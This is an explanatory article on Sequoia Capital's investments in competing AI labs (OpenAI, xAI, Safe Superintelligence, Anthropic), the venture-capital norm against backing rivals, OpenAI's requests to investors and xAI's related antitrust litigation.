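# Sequoia Capital's investments in rival AI labs and the debate over conflicts of interest

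## Sequoia's stakes in four AI labs and the rule it used to follow

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, invests in young technology companies. Since 2021 it has backed four frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023 and has since merged into the rocket company SpaceX; Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024; and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The four compete for researchers, chips and capital. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic also compete for customers, while Safe Superintelligence set out to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system.

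Venture firms have traditionally avoided investing in direct competitors of companies they already own a stake in. Owning stakes in rivals creates a portfolio conflict, in which the firm's duties to and interests in one company clash with those in another. Sequoia once gave up $21 million to follow this custom, so its AI investments have started a debate about whether the custom was worth keeping and whether it ever suited companies as large and expensive as these.

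### How a venture firm works

Most of the money a venture firm invests comes from its funds' limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, foundations and rich families. The firm's own partners choose the companies, collect an annual fee, and keep a share of any profit, commonly about a fifth, called carried interest. Their first financial duty is to the limited partners, which can conflict with the interests of the companies they fund. The newsletter vcstarterkit gives the example of an investor who has funded one maker of no-code software tools and, a year later, hears of an excellent team starting another. The limited partners might profit from a stake in both, but the first company's own investor would then be funding its competitor.

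Companies raise this money in funding rounds, in which they issue new shares and sell them to a group of investors at an agreed price. One or more lead investors negotiate the terms and usually buy a large part of the shares. Rounds are named in alphabetical order, starting with Series A. In its Series H of May 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. The investors together therefore received 65/965 of the company, or about 6.7%.

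Investors often get a board seat or information rights along with their shares. A board seat lets a partner at the investment firm read the board's papers and vote on the largest decisions, such as hiring or dismissing the chief executive, approving a budget or selling the company. Information rights are contractual and let an investor see a private company's confidential figures and plans even without a seat. Early investors who lead a round tend to get both, but an investor who buys a small stake in a very large company at a late stage may get neither.

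### The rule against funding competitors

The custom was a professional norm, and some firms interpreted it more strictly than others. The reason people give most often for it is confidentiality. A partner who has read one company's product plans cannot forget them when a competitor asks for advice, and even a scrupulous partner will struggle to prove that nothing leaked. Founders who suspect a leak tell their investors less, which leaves the investors less able to help.

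Loyalty is also a concern. Venture firms attract founders by offering help, such as introductions to customers and candidates for senior jobs, and a firm with two companies in one market has to decide which of them gets a good candidate. A second investment can also look like a judgment on the first. Because a firm depends on its reputation among founders, it has a selfish reason to turn down some deals that would make money.

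All of this depends on knowing which companies compete, and Sequoia's best-known test of the rule turned on exactly that.

### Finix and Stripe

Finix, a San Francisco payments software company, announced a $35 million Series B led by Sequoia on February 4, 2020. Sequoia was already a large shareholder in Stripe, the online payments company. It had led Stripe's Series A in 2012, and Stripe was worth around $35 billion by 2020, according to a TechCrunch article that DP Tribune republished.

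Sequoia's partners had considered the overlap between Finix and Stripe before they invested and decided there was no conflict. Axios' *Behind Sequoia's stumble* (2020) describes their reasoning. Finix sold components that a software business could use to build its own payments system, and its clients had to become payments companies themselves, carrying the risks and keeping the extra revenue. Stripe sold a finished service and did that work for its clients. Sequoia had consulted payments specialists, who understood the difference. Only after investing did it learn that ordinary merchants and software firms saw two companies offering to solve the same problem.

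Within weeks of the announcement, Sequoia told Finix that it had a conflict of interest and offered to hand back its shares, board seat and information rights without asking for its $21 million back. Malartu's *Free money* (2020) reprinted a TechCrunch report that gave this figure and described the exit as the first of its kind in Sequoia's history. Finix kept the money and resold some of the returned shares for another $10 million in a deal led by Inspired Capital, so it ended up with $45 million from a $35 million round. If the new buyers paid the original price, Finix resold fewer than half of Sequoia's shares, and every other shareholder owned a larger fraction of the company than the first deal would have left them.

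Pat Grady, the Sequoia partner who had led the investment, said the decision had "everything to do with Sequoia's desire to honor our commitments." Axios understood that Stripe had not asked Sequoia to leave. It could not find out whether Sequoia had discussed Finix with Stripe beforehand, or whether Sequoia would reimburse its limited partners, whose money it had in effect given away.

The episode is good evidence that Sequoia's partners believed in the rule, or at least thought founders expected them to, but weaker evidence of how much they would pay to keep it. At Stripe's valuation, each 1% of the company was worth $350 million, so $21 million was a modest price for staying on good terms with it. Finix was also small, so leaving it was an easier test than walking away from a company that might become as big as Stripe.

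### A different practice in China

Sequoia's Chinese business, which the investor Neil Shen ran with its own partners and funds, worked differently. It owned shares in both Meituan, which sold group discounts and food delivery, and Dianping, a restaurant-review site that had started selling the same services. The two companies spent heavily on subsidies to take customers from each other. Sequoia pressed for a merger, which would end a price war it was helping to fund on both sides, and the companies combined in October 2015. Sequoia also favored the 2016 deal in which Uber gave up its Chinese operation in return for shares in its local rival Didi, though Sequoia's exact holdings in Uber and Didi are less clear than its holdings in Meituan and Dianping.

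The rule was therefore never absolute across all of Sequoia's businesses. How far this counts against the American partners is debatable, since different people made the Chinese decisions, in a market where backing rivals was more common. The Chinese arm is now an independent firm, HongShan. When Sequoia announced the split in June 2023, its leaders cited conflicts between the different arms' portfolios as one reason.

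### The four stakes

Sequoia has not published what it paid for any of its lab holdings. The dates are firmer than the amounts.

| Lab | When Sequoia invested | Size of the whole round | Sequoia's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2021 | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | May 2024 | $6 billion | Not public |
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | Not public |
| Anthropic, Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | About $0.5 billion, by subtraction |
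| Anthropic, Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $2.5 billion, as reported |

Sequoia bought its stake in OpenAI a year before ChatGPT's release, when investors valued OpenAI at about $14 billion. The purchase created no conflict then because Sequoia held no stake in another frontier lab.

Sequoia first clearly departed from its old rule when it invested in xAI in May 2024. Musk had founded xAI explicitly to challenge OpenAI, and had sued OpenAI less than three months before the round. Sequoia had other reasons to stay close to Musk, since it already owned shares in SpaceX and in 2022 had committed $800 million to his purchase of Twitter. The investment can be read as a bet on a founder it was already backing, but it still gave the firm stakes in two openly hostile rivals. Sequoia invested in Safe Superintelligence that September, shortly before OpenAI asked investors in its new round not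 to fund a list of competitors.

Sequoia's xAI stake has changed form twice. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter, which converted Sequoia's Twitter investment into more xAI shares. SpaceX then bought xAI with its own stock in February 2026, so Sequoia now holds SpaceX shares instead. SpaceX went public that summer in an offering that initially raised $75 billion. Sequoia's stake in Musk's AI models is now part of its holding in a listed company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. The number of SpaceX shares it has kept is not public.

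### New leaders and the move into Anthropic

Roelof Botha was running Sequoia when it invested in xAI and Safe Superintelligence. He had argued publicly that venture capital had too much money for the number of good companies. In November 2025, Alfred Lin and Pat Grady took over as "co-stewards", the firm's term, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia raises $7 billion for its biggest-ever late-stage fund*. Grady had earlier explained the firm's retreat from Finix.

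Sequoia already had stakes in three competing labs when its new leaders took charge, so the firm had abandoned the rule before then. The new leaders quickly added the fourth lab and invested larger sums. The Information described a firm racing to win AI deals and reported that a delegation of partners courted the chip startup Etched, which Sequoia had passed over in 2023.

Sequoia's first investment in Anthropic became public on January 18, 2026, when the Financial Times reported that the firm was joining a round at a $350 billion valuation. Palyekar (2026), in *Sequoia to join GIC, Coatue in Anthropic investment, FT reports*, relayed the news for Reuters. The Decoder's *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment amid $25 billion raise* reports that the round's leaders, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the American investor Coatue, were each putting in $1.5 billion.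 Some later accounts mistakenly attribute that amount to Sequoia. In February, Anthropic confirmed Sequoia's participation by naming it among the investors in its Series G. The round raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, which equals the January valuation plus the new cash.

In April Sequoia closed a late-stage fund of about $7 billion, twice the size of its 2022 predecessor. Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia’s New Leaders Raise About $7 Billion for Biggest Bets* (2026) linked the fund to both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose computing bills had driven record fundraising. Sequoia was evidently preparing to keep financing two direct competitors.

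The following month the partners discussed putting another $1 billion into Anthropic and settled on $2.5 billion, according to the Chinese news brief *红杉资本据悉完成一轮100亿美元募资，决定向Anthropic追加投资25亿美元* from TMTPost. Anthropic named Sequoia, Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer and Greenoaks as the leads of the Series H.

Sequoia raised a total of $10 billion for its growth and expansion funds, a figure sometimes mistakenly given as its investment in Anthropic. The total probably includes the $7 billion from April, since press accounts describe each sum as the first fundraising under Lin and Grady. Dina (2026), in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’*, treats the $10 billion as a commitment to AI, manufacturing, defense and energy together.

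### How much of Anthropic Sequoia owns

By November, Sequoia had spent $3 billion on Anthropic and owned about 1% of it, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns* (Dina, 2026). Sequoia spent $2.5 billion of that in May, which leaves roughly $500 million for its first purchase.

The dollar amounts are consistent with each other but not with the percentage. At a valuation of $965 billion, $2.5 billion buys 0.26% of a company. At February's valuation of $380 billion, $500 million buys 0.13%, which the Series H would have diluted slightly, for a total of about 0.4%. Even if Sequoia had invested the whole $3 billion at the February valuation, it would have received only 0.8%. It may also have bought shares from earlier investors at a lower price, or the percentage may have been rounded up. With Anthropic worth around $1.1 trillion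 the day after its stock market debut, a 0.4% stake would be worth about $4 billion and a 1% stake about $11 billion.

Anthropic's listing has not settled how much of the company Sequoia owns. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. American rules require a company going public to name outside holders of more than 5% of its voting shares and anyone selling in the offering. No venture firm owns that much of Anthropic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so the prospectus did not have to disclose Sequoia's stake unless Sequoia was selling. Sequoia seems to have been buying instead. Bloomberg's sources expected it to buy more shares in the offering, along with Iconiq, Lightspeed, Accel and Altimeter, but gave no figure for Sequoia alone.

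### Board seats and information

No Sequoia partner appears on the latest available list of Anthropic's board members. In May 2026 Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, counted seven directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei, the Confluent co-founder Jay Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the Novartis chief Vas Narasimhan, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Razavi is the only venture investor among them. Anthropic's announcements of Liddell's and Narasimhan's appointments match that list.

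Sequoia would also find it hard to gain influence through its votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. On nearly everything else, a single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all the ordinary shareholders combined.

OpenAI also had no Sequoia partner on its board when it restructured in October 2025. There is less evidence about the boards of Safe Superintelligence, which discloses very little about its governance, and of SpaceX since its listing.

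An investor without a board seat can still receive confidential information. Sequoia helped to lead a $65 billion round, and lead investors normally examine a company's books before they agree on a price. Many also negotiate the right to keep seeing them. Such rights usually end when a company goes public, because it must then publish its accounts, so any contractual access Sequoia had at Anthropic has probably ended. OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence were private when Sequoia invested, and the terms it obtained from them are not public.

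## The case for keeping investors out of rival labs

An investor with stakes in two competing labs can harm either one by passing its confidential information to the other or by withholding help. Supporters of the old rule think the danger grows with the value of the secrets, and a frontier lab's secrets are worth a great deal. OpenAI has pressed this view on its investors and defended it in court. Because of the lawsuit, its dealings with investors are unusually well documented.

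### How a secret could reach a rival

What an investor could leak depends on its access to the company. Directors see the most, and board observers, who attend meetings but can't vote, may see nearly as much. Investors with only information rights usually receive just financial statements and forecasts.

Investors can also learn confidential information without a board seat or information rights. Before a funding round, prospective investors study the company's accounts and question its managers, and they remember what they learned even if they decline to invest. Founders also ask investors they trust for advice, and may tell them things that no contract requires the company to share. Sequoia probably saw Anthropic's confidential figures before the Series H, when it already owned part of OpenAI.

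The information must then reach whoever deals with the competitor. If one partner looks after both labs, that partner already has it. If each lab has a different partner, the firm can keep each partner out of discussions about the other's company, as investment banks do with teams that advise competing clients. This is harder in a small partnership whose members decide on investments together, and the labs have to trust the firm to do it.

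A partner can let one lab's confidential information shape advice to another without disclosing it. Suppose a partner reads in one lab's board papers that it will halve its prices in March. In January, the founder of a second lab asks the same partner whether to sign a long contract for chips that will pay off only if prices hold. The partner could advise caution without mentioning the price cut, and the first lab would never find out. This could happen in a phone call, though a seat on the second lab's board would create more occasions for it. Supporters of the rule want to restrict the investment itself because a lab can usually find out who has invested in its competitors, but not what a partner was thinking.

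OpenAI's lawyers also argued that exclusivity makes investors more useful. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted their argument in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The lawyers wrote that experienced venture firms bring management and financial expertise to a new business, and that they help more if they can see its proprietary information. They warned that this information could be misused if the firm were also closely involved with a competitor, but the quoted passage gives no example of an actual leak.

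### Help for one lab at the other's expense

The loyalty argument is that owning a stake in a rival weakens an investor's incentive to help a company, even if the investor never shares secrets. Suppose a venture firm owns 1% of one lab and 0.4% of another, and both labs want a contract that would add $1 billion to the winner's value. With only the first stake, the firm would gain $10 million if that lab won and nothing if it lost. With both stakes, it would gain $10 million if the first lab won and $4 million if the second did, so its incentive to help the first lab would fall from $10 million to $6 million. It would also make more money if the second lab lost the contract to the first than if the second lab won it.

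The conflict matters less when the investor was not going to give much help anyway, so the argument has less force for today's largest labs than for the small companies where the custom developed. A startup with ten employees may depend on its investors' introductions. OpenAI and Anthropic need them less, and a shareholder with a fraction of 1% cannot do much to hold them back. Even a large lab, however, might lose a sought-after researcher to a competitor because an investor introduced them.

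### The "soft promise" of 2022

OpenAI's leaders were discussing limits on their investors before ChatGPT came out. The discussion arose from a dispute over Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who had backed OpenAI early and sat on its board but had also co-founded a competing lab, Inflection. Heath reproduced messages about the dispute from October 2022 in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a column for The Verge. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he felt betrayed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Hoffman had supported OpenAI when nobody else would and had been crucial to its first deal with Microsoft, but had made a careless decision.

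Altman then said that OpenAI had "the leverage to ask for a soft promise" from new investors not to invest in competitors, and added that few companies ever get to do that. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, planned to go further. He was about to meet Patrick Collison, who runs Stripe, the company at the center of Sequoia's retreat from Finix. Brockman meant to offer Collison a place in a tender, a sale of existing shares, "under the condition of not investing in AGI/big model competitors". AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can.

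The messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, when the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026 (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). They are good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted, since they were writing privately to each other. Altman wrote about what OpenAI was strong enough to ask for and did not mention confidentiality. But Hoffman was a director with access to the board's papers and had helped start a competitor, so the dispute that prompted the idea was the kind of conflict the confidentiality argument describes.

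Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had discussed conflicts of interest in detail and decided that directors could not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced language models. In April 2023 Altman nevertheless told the board that Adam D'Angelo, another director, seemed to need to step down over a conflict. D'Angelo ran Quora, which offered models from OpenAI and some of its competitors through its product Poe but did not train such models itself. Toner testified that Altman's only objection to Poe turned out to be its use of Anthropic's models, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove an active director. Toner later helped to fire Altman, so this is an opponent's account. It still illustrates a practical difficulty with any rule against funding competitors, which is that whoever decides what counts as a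 competitor can stretch the definition to suit other purposes.

### A list of five companies

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital and Tiger Global. During the round it asked investors not to fund five companies, according to *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, a Reuters report by Hu, Tong and Cai based on unnamed sources. Three were the frontier labs Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The other two were Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Glean, which sells software for searching a company's internal documents.

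The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal were the first to report some of the names. The Information listed four of the companies, leaving out Glean, and cited two people with direct knowledge of the request.

Reuters and The Information reported that the request was not binding. Reuters added that it did not apply to past investors or to investments they had already made. By that account, the request did not cover Sequoia's stakes in xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Sequoia did not invest in Anthropic until more than a year later. One of The Information's sources said OpenAI would not punish investors who funded a competitor afterwards. An investor who had written a large check in the round told The Information that OpenAI's objection alone would not stop such a deal.

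Reuters reported that OpenAI's request was unusual because it listed specific companies. Late-stage investors were already used to backing competitors, and Fidelity, for one, had invested in both OpenAI and xAI. The list included Perplexity and Glean as well as other frontier labs, which Reuters took as a sign that OpenAI planned to sell more tools to businesses and consumers. Confidentiality could justify naming Perplexity and Glean, since an investor who knew those plans could warn either company. But naming them also meant that OpenAI was asking investors to stay out of markets it was still entering.

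### What Altman denied

Musk and xAI claimed that OpenAI had required investors in its October 2024 round to promise not to fund its competitors. Altman called the claim false in a sworn declaration in February 2025. He stated that he had not told any investor in the round that their ability to invest depended on not funding competitors, and that to his knowledge no one else at OpenAI had either. OpenAI had told investors who were going to receive its confidential information on an ongoing basis that it would need to end their access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. Altman said this was necessary to prevent misuse of the information and that he understood it to be standard in the industry.

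xAI had filed declarations of its own, which give a harsher account. One witness called it common knowledge among investors that OpenAI required a promise not to fund competitors before it would allocate any shares. xAI's chief financial officer recounted a conversation with a venture investor who had backed OpenAI and would not invest in xAI because of the demand.

| Account | What OpenAI told investors | Was it a condition of investing? | Consequence of funding a competitor |
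|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Avoid five named companies | Not legally binding | None reported |
| The Information | Avoid four named companies | No contractual duty | No punishment, according to one source |
| Altman's declaration | Certain investors' access to information would depend on avoiding non-passive investments in competitors | No | Loss of information rights |
| xAI's declarations | Do not fund competitors | Yes | None specified |

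The press reports and Altman's declaration are compatible. OpenAI could have asked everyone in the round to stay away from the listed companies, without making the request legally binding, and separately told investors with information rights that they would lose those rights if they invested in one. Altman denied imposing a condition on investing but, in the passage the judge quoted, did not deny making a request. The Information's source may have spoken of "no punishment" because they did not consider losing access to confidential figures a punishment, or because they were thinking of investors who had no such access.

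Altman's account conflicts with the first of xAI's declarations over whether OpenAI required the promise. Brockman's plan for Collison shows that OpenAI's leaders had considered such a condition two years earlier, but it does not contradict Altman's declaration, which covers only the October 2024 round.

The confidentiality argument supports the arrangement Altman described much better than it supports the reported request. If OpenAI worries that an investor will pass its plans to Anthropic, it can stop sharing them with that investor. The investor would still know what it had already learned, but the damage would be limited. Asking an investor who never sees confidential information to avoid Anthropic protects no secrets, so the request would need another justification, such as loyalty or an advantage over competitors that need the same money.

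How much the arrangement would restrict a firm like Sequoia depends on what "non-passive" means. Sequoia's purchase of $2.5 billion of Anthropic shares falls between taking a seat on a competitor's board, which is clearly non-passive, and buying every listed company as an index fund does, which is clearly passive. Leading a round and negotiating its price is active in the ordinary sense, but a contract might define the term by board seats or access to information, and a lead investor without a seat could then count as passive.

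### xAI's objection

xAI saw a danger in OpenAI asking investors not to back its rivals. Building a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and few investors can supply that much. If the leading lab persuades enough of them to stay away, its competitors may fail for lack of money even if their technology is good. Musk's revised lawsuit, as Fortune (2025) quoted it, called OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft a monopoly that was "actively trying to eliminate competitors, such as xAI" by extracting promises from investors.

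Musk and xAI based the claim on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. They asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI from making or enforcing such agreements until the case ended. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

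Courts read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. They consider a few practices so harmful that they condemn them without studying the market. One is the group boycott, in which competitors combine to cut another company off from suppliers or customers it needs. Courts judge all other restraints under the "rule of reason", examining the market and the restraint's actual effect on competition. xAI relied mainly on the boycott theory because it would then not have to prove an effect on competition.

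### The ruling of March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on March 4, 2025. She ruled that Musk lacked standing to bring this claim because he had shown no injury of his own, so she considered only xAI's case.

The boycott theory failed because xAI did not show that competitors had agreed to a boycott. xAI pointed to Microsoft and OpenAI, but the judge found no admissible evidence of such an agreement between them and held that Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI did not prove one. xAI also argued that OpenAI had acted as the hub of a boycott and pressed its investors to join. That claim required proof that the investors had agreed with each other, so showing that OpenAI had pressed each of them separately would not have been enough.

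xAI's evidence for the request itself was also thin. It had attached three news articles, from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. The judge gave them little weight because they were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from a single investor. Its other declarations arrived with its final brief, too late for OpenAI to respond, so the judge disregarded them. She added that the few items xAI had only just learned of would not have changed the result, since they either repeated hearsay or described customary practice among investors.

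Investors had an obvious reason to stay silent, since OpenAI might have excluded them from its next funding round if they testified against it. This makes the lack of testimony weaker evidence that nothing happened. But xAI had the burden of proof and had not met it.

The judge also found that xAI had failed to rebut OpenAI's business reason for preferring exclusive investors, which concerned sharing sensitive information. xAI's fallback claim, under the rule of reason, required evidence that the restriction cut it off from something it needed to compete, that OpenAI was dominant, and that no plausible gain in efficiency justified the restriction. She wrote that the plaintiffs had "woefully failed" to support those elements.

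xAI argued that it faced irreparable harm because early leaders in AI gain advantages that later money cannot undo, but its only evidence was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive about OpenAI's two-year lead. It did not dispute that it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. That fundraising shows that OpenAI had not deprived xAI of capital, but xAI might have raised more, or on better terms, without the requests, and few founders can raise money as easily as Musk. Anthropic, which was on the same list, raised $95 billion in its two rounds of early 2026, which also counts against xAI's theory.

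Gonzalez Rogers did not decide what OpenAI had told its investors. She wrote that the court "takes no position on the ultimate issue of fact" and called the outcome debatable. She was ruling on an early and incomplete record, before the 2022 messages became public.

### The antitrust claims since then

The judge offered a fast trial on whether OpenAI could lawfully convert to a for-profit company and proposed pausing the remaining claims. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), dated May 22, still included the Section 1 claim, along with claims under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolies, and California's antitrust law.

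The trial that opened in spring 2026 did not include those claims. Fortune (2026) reported beforehand that the case before the jury had narrowed to unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which concern OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jurors did not rule on the merits of even these two claims, according to Fortune (2026).

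On the day of the verdict, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that the antitrust claims could still go to a second phase, and that Musk's lawyers were preparing for one as well as for an appeal. Three weeks of testimony about fierce competition among AI companies had made the claims harder to prove. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", which does not help Musk, who must show that OpenAI dominates it.

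Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in a separate antitrust case over its partnership with Apple, not its investors. They settled with Apple in September 2026 but continued the case against OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026).

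## The case for backing several labs at once

Many of OpenAI's investors have also funded Anthropic. By September 2026, at least 95 investors had put money into both companies, according to PitchBook, which tracks private investment. *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, names Sequoia, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter among them. PitchBook listed roughly 300 investors in Anthropic and 230 in OpenAI, so about a third of Anthropic's investors and two-fifths of OpenAI's had backed both.

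Some investors on PitchBook's lists bought their shares from employees or earlier investors. The labs may have told these buyers very little, so the count probably overstates how many investors have close relationships with the labs. Sequoia bought OpenAI shares from other holders at a $20 billion valuation, according to The Information, but it has also joined several of OpenAI's funding rounds.

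The custom against backing competitors was weakening long before the AI boom. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (2024) reports that the share of startups with the same venture investor as another company in their industry or product market rose from less than 10% in 1995 to more than 50% in 2018. Many companies in the same industry do not compete directly, so these figures overstate how often investors backed competitors.

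Sequoia's leaders appear not to have publicly defended their stakes in rival labs, though they have said more about the size of the market. In September 2026, Grady told Boston College's investment committee that AI companies could compete for a services market worth $10 trillion to $20 trillion, compared with $650 billion for software, according to *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026). If Grady is right, several labs could become very valuable, and a firm that backed only one would miss the others. This is an inference from his forecast, and he is not known to have made the argument himself.

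### More money than one firm can supply

By September 2026, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion, over 50 times the $2.4 billion Facebook raised before it went public in 2012. OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion, about nine times the roughly $20 billion Uber raised before its listing in 2019.

Even a large venture firm can supply only a small part of such sums. If Sequoia had put its entire $7 billion late-stage fund into Anthropic's Series H, the fund would have covered about a tenth of the round. Menlo Ventures could not invest enough from its ordinary funds, so in 2024 it pooled money from many small investors in a separate $750 million vehicle to buy more Anthropic shares. Thrive Capital set up a similar vehicle for OpenAI.

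If every investor had to choose one lab, each lab would have fewer places to raise money. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) describes how both companies turned to some of the same investors because they needed so much capital. A one-lab rule might also favor the lab that asked first. That concern, which is close to xAI's complaint about OpenAI's requests, gives people who worry about competition a reason to welcome shared investors.

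The argument explains why the labs accept such investors better than it explains why any particular firm needs stakes in rival labs. Sequoia supplied less than 4% of Anthropic's Series H. Anthropic had about 300 investors, so it could probably have found that money elsewhere.

### The cost of missing the winner

A venture fund can lose only what it invests, but a successful company can return many times that amount. Suppose a fund already owns part of one lab and can put $500 million into another. If it invests and the second lab fails, it loses $500 million. If it stays out and the lab's value rises tenfold, it misses a profit of $4.5 billion. If failure and a tenfold rise are the only possible outcomes, the investment breaks even on average when the chance of success is one in ten. Under the old rule, the fund would have to decline even if the chance were one in two.

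Investors found it hard to pick the winners early. More than 20 firms turned Anthropic down, according to Anjney Midha, who did invest. Bessemer Venture Partners invested after its staff warned in an April 2024 memo that the firm could lose some or all of its money. At the listing price, Bessemer's stake was worth about $10 billion, and Menlo's and Lightspeed's were worth about $25 billion each (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). At least four venture firms were in line to make ten times their money or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

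Much of this profit goes to the funds' limited partners. Menlo's Matt Murphy said the job was "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments." A firm that turned down Anthropic out of loyalty to OpenAI would have cost its limited partners money. It would also have found the decision awkward to explain when it next raised a fund. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group said few large funds want to admit that they missed both companies.

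Sequoia had already missed gains by waiting to invest in Anthropic. Botha had avoided the company, according to The Decoder. In September 2025, Anthropic raised money at a post-money valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). By the time Sequoia invested the following February, the valuation before new cash was $350 billion, so shares bought in September had nearly doubled in value.

These examples come from a company that succeeded, and its backers' profits are easier to see than the losses of people who invested in weaker labs. The largest gains also went to investors who bought early. Sequoia put most of its money in at a valuation of $965 billion, so Anthropic would have to be worth almost $10 trillion for those shares to rise tenfold. At the listing price, those shares had gained roughly 40% in six months, after allowing for the cash Anthropic raised in the offering. That is an excellent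 return, but missing it would not have ruined a venture firm.

Limited partners can also spread their money across rival labs themselves. A university endowment could invest in one venture firm that backs OpenAI and another that backs Anthropic, giving it a stake in both labs without either firm having a conflict. But the best-known funds turn away some investors, so some endowments would prefer that their existing managers back several labs.

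### Is a late stake like a listed share?

The closest thing to a defense from Sequoia's side comes from an anonymous person familiar with the firm. According to a Financial Times report summarized by The Decoder, this person said Anthropic's early 2026 round had become so large that it was closer to an equity investment than to traditional venture capital. Venture firms always buy equity, so the person presumably meant that the purchase resembled buying shares in a listed company. Few people object when a pension fund owns shares in competing listed companies, such as Ford and General Motors.

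This argument has some merit. Large asset managers, which routinely own competing listed companies, were already investing in Anthropic. Fidelity co-led the September 2025 round, and funds affiliated with BlackRock took part. By May 2026 Anthropic had annualized revenue above $47 billion, far more than most listed companies. When Sequoia invested in xAI in 2024, The Information likened backing rival labs to buying an index fund of technology stocks.

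But an index fund doesn't negotiate share prices or question a company's managers before investing, as the lead investors in a round like the Series H normally do. The comparison fits better now that Anthropic is public and Sequoia can buy its shares on the Nasdaq.

Common ownership, in which the same investor owns shares in several competing listed companies, may not be harmless either. The American Economic Association's *Shareholder overlap and drug market competition* (2026) summarizes research by Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol, who found that after a drug's patent expired, generic manufacturers were significantly less likely to launch a cheaper version if they shared institutional shareholders with the brand-name company.

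### Asking both chief executives

Sound Ventures, which the talent manager Guy Oseary and the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded, handled the conflict differently. It had already invested in OpenAI when Dario Amodei and another Anthropic executive, Neerav Kingsland, visited Oseary's home around 2023 to ask for money. Oseary liked the pitch. Sound then got permission from both Altman and Amodei to own shares in the two companies, a person familiar with the matter told The New York Times.

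According to *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (John, 2026), Sound Ventures invested about $435 million in Anthropic, including $35 million in its 2023 Series C. The firm's stake of about 0.5% was worth roughly $7 billion shortly before the listing.

If the account is right, Altman agreed to this within about a year of telling colleagues that OpenAI could ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors. He was evidently willing to make exceptions, at least for a small investor with useful connections. Asking permission also solves part of the confidentiality problem, because each company knows about the other investment and can decide what to share with the investor. Asking works less well when a founder needs the money too badly to refuse. Sequoia has not said whether it asked Altman before investing in xAI or Anthropic.

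### How much money, and how much power

Venture firms used to own much larger stakes in the companies they backed. Accel held 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark held 11% of Uber. Each firm also had a partner on the board of the company it backed.

Sequoia reportedly owns about 1% of Anthropic, although its known purchases account for only about 0.4%. The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees. The table applies that valuation to both ownership estimates. Facebook went public at about $104 billion and Uber at about $82 billion.

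| Investor and company | Share of the company at listing | Value at the listing price | Partner on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accel in Facebook, 2012 | 11.4% | About $12 billion | Yes |
| Benchmark in Uber, 2019 | 11% | About $9 billion | Yes |
| Sequoia in Anthropic, 2026 | 0.4% to 1% | $6 billion to $15 billion | None known |

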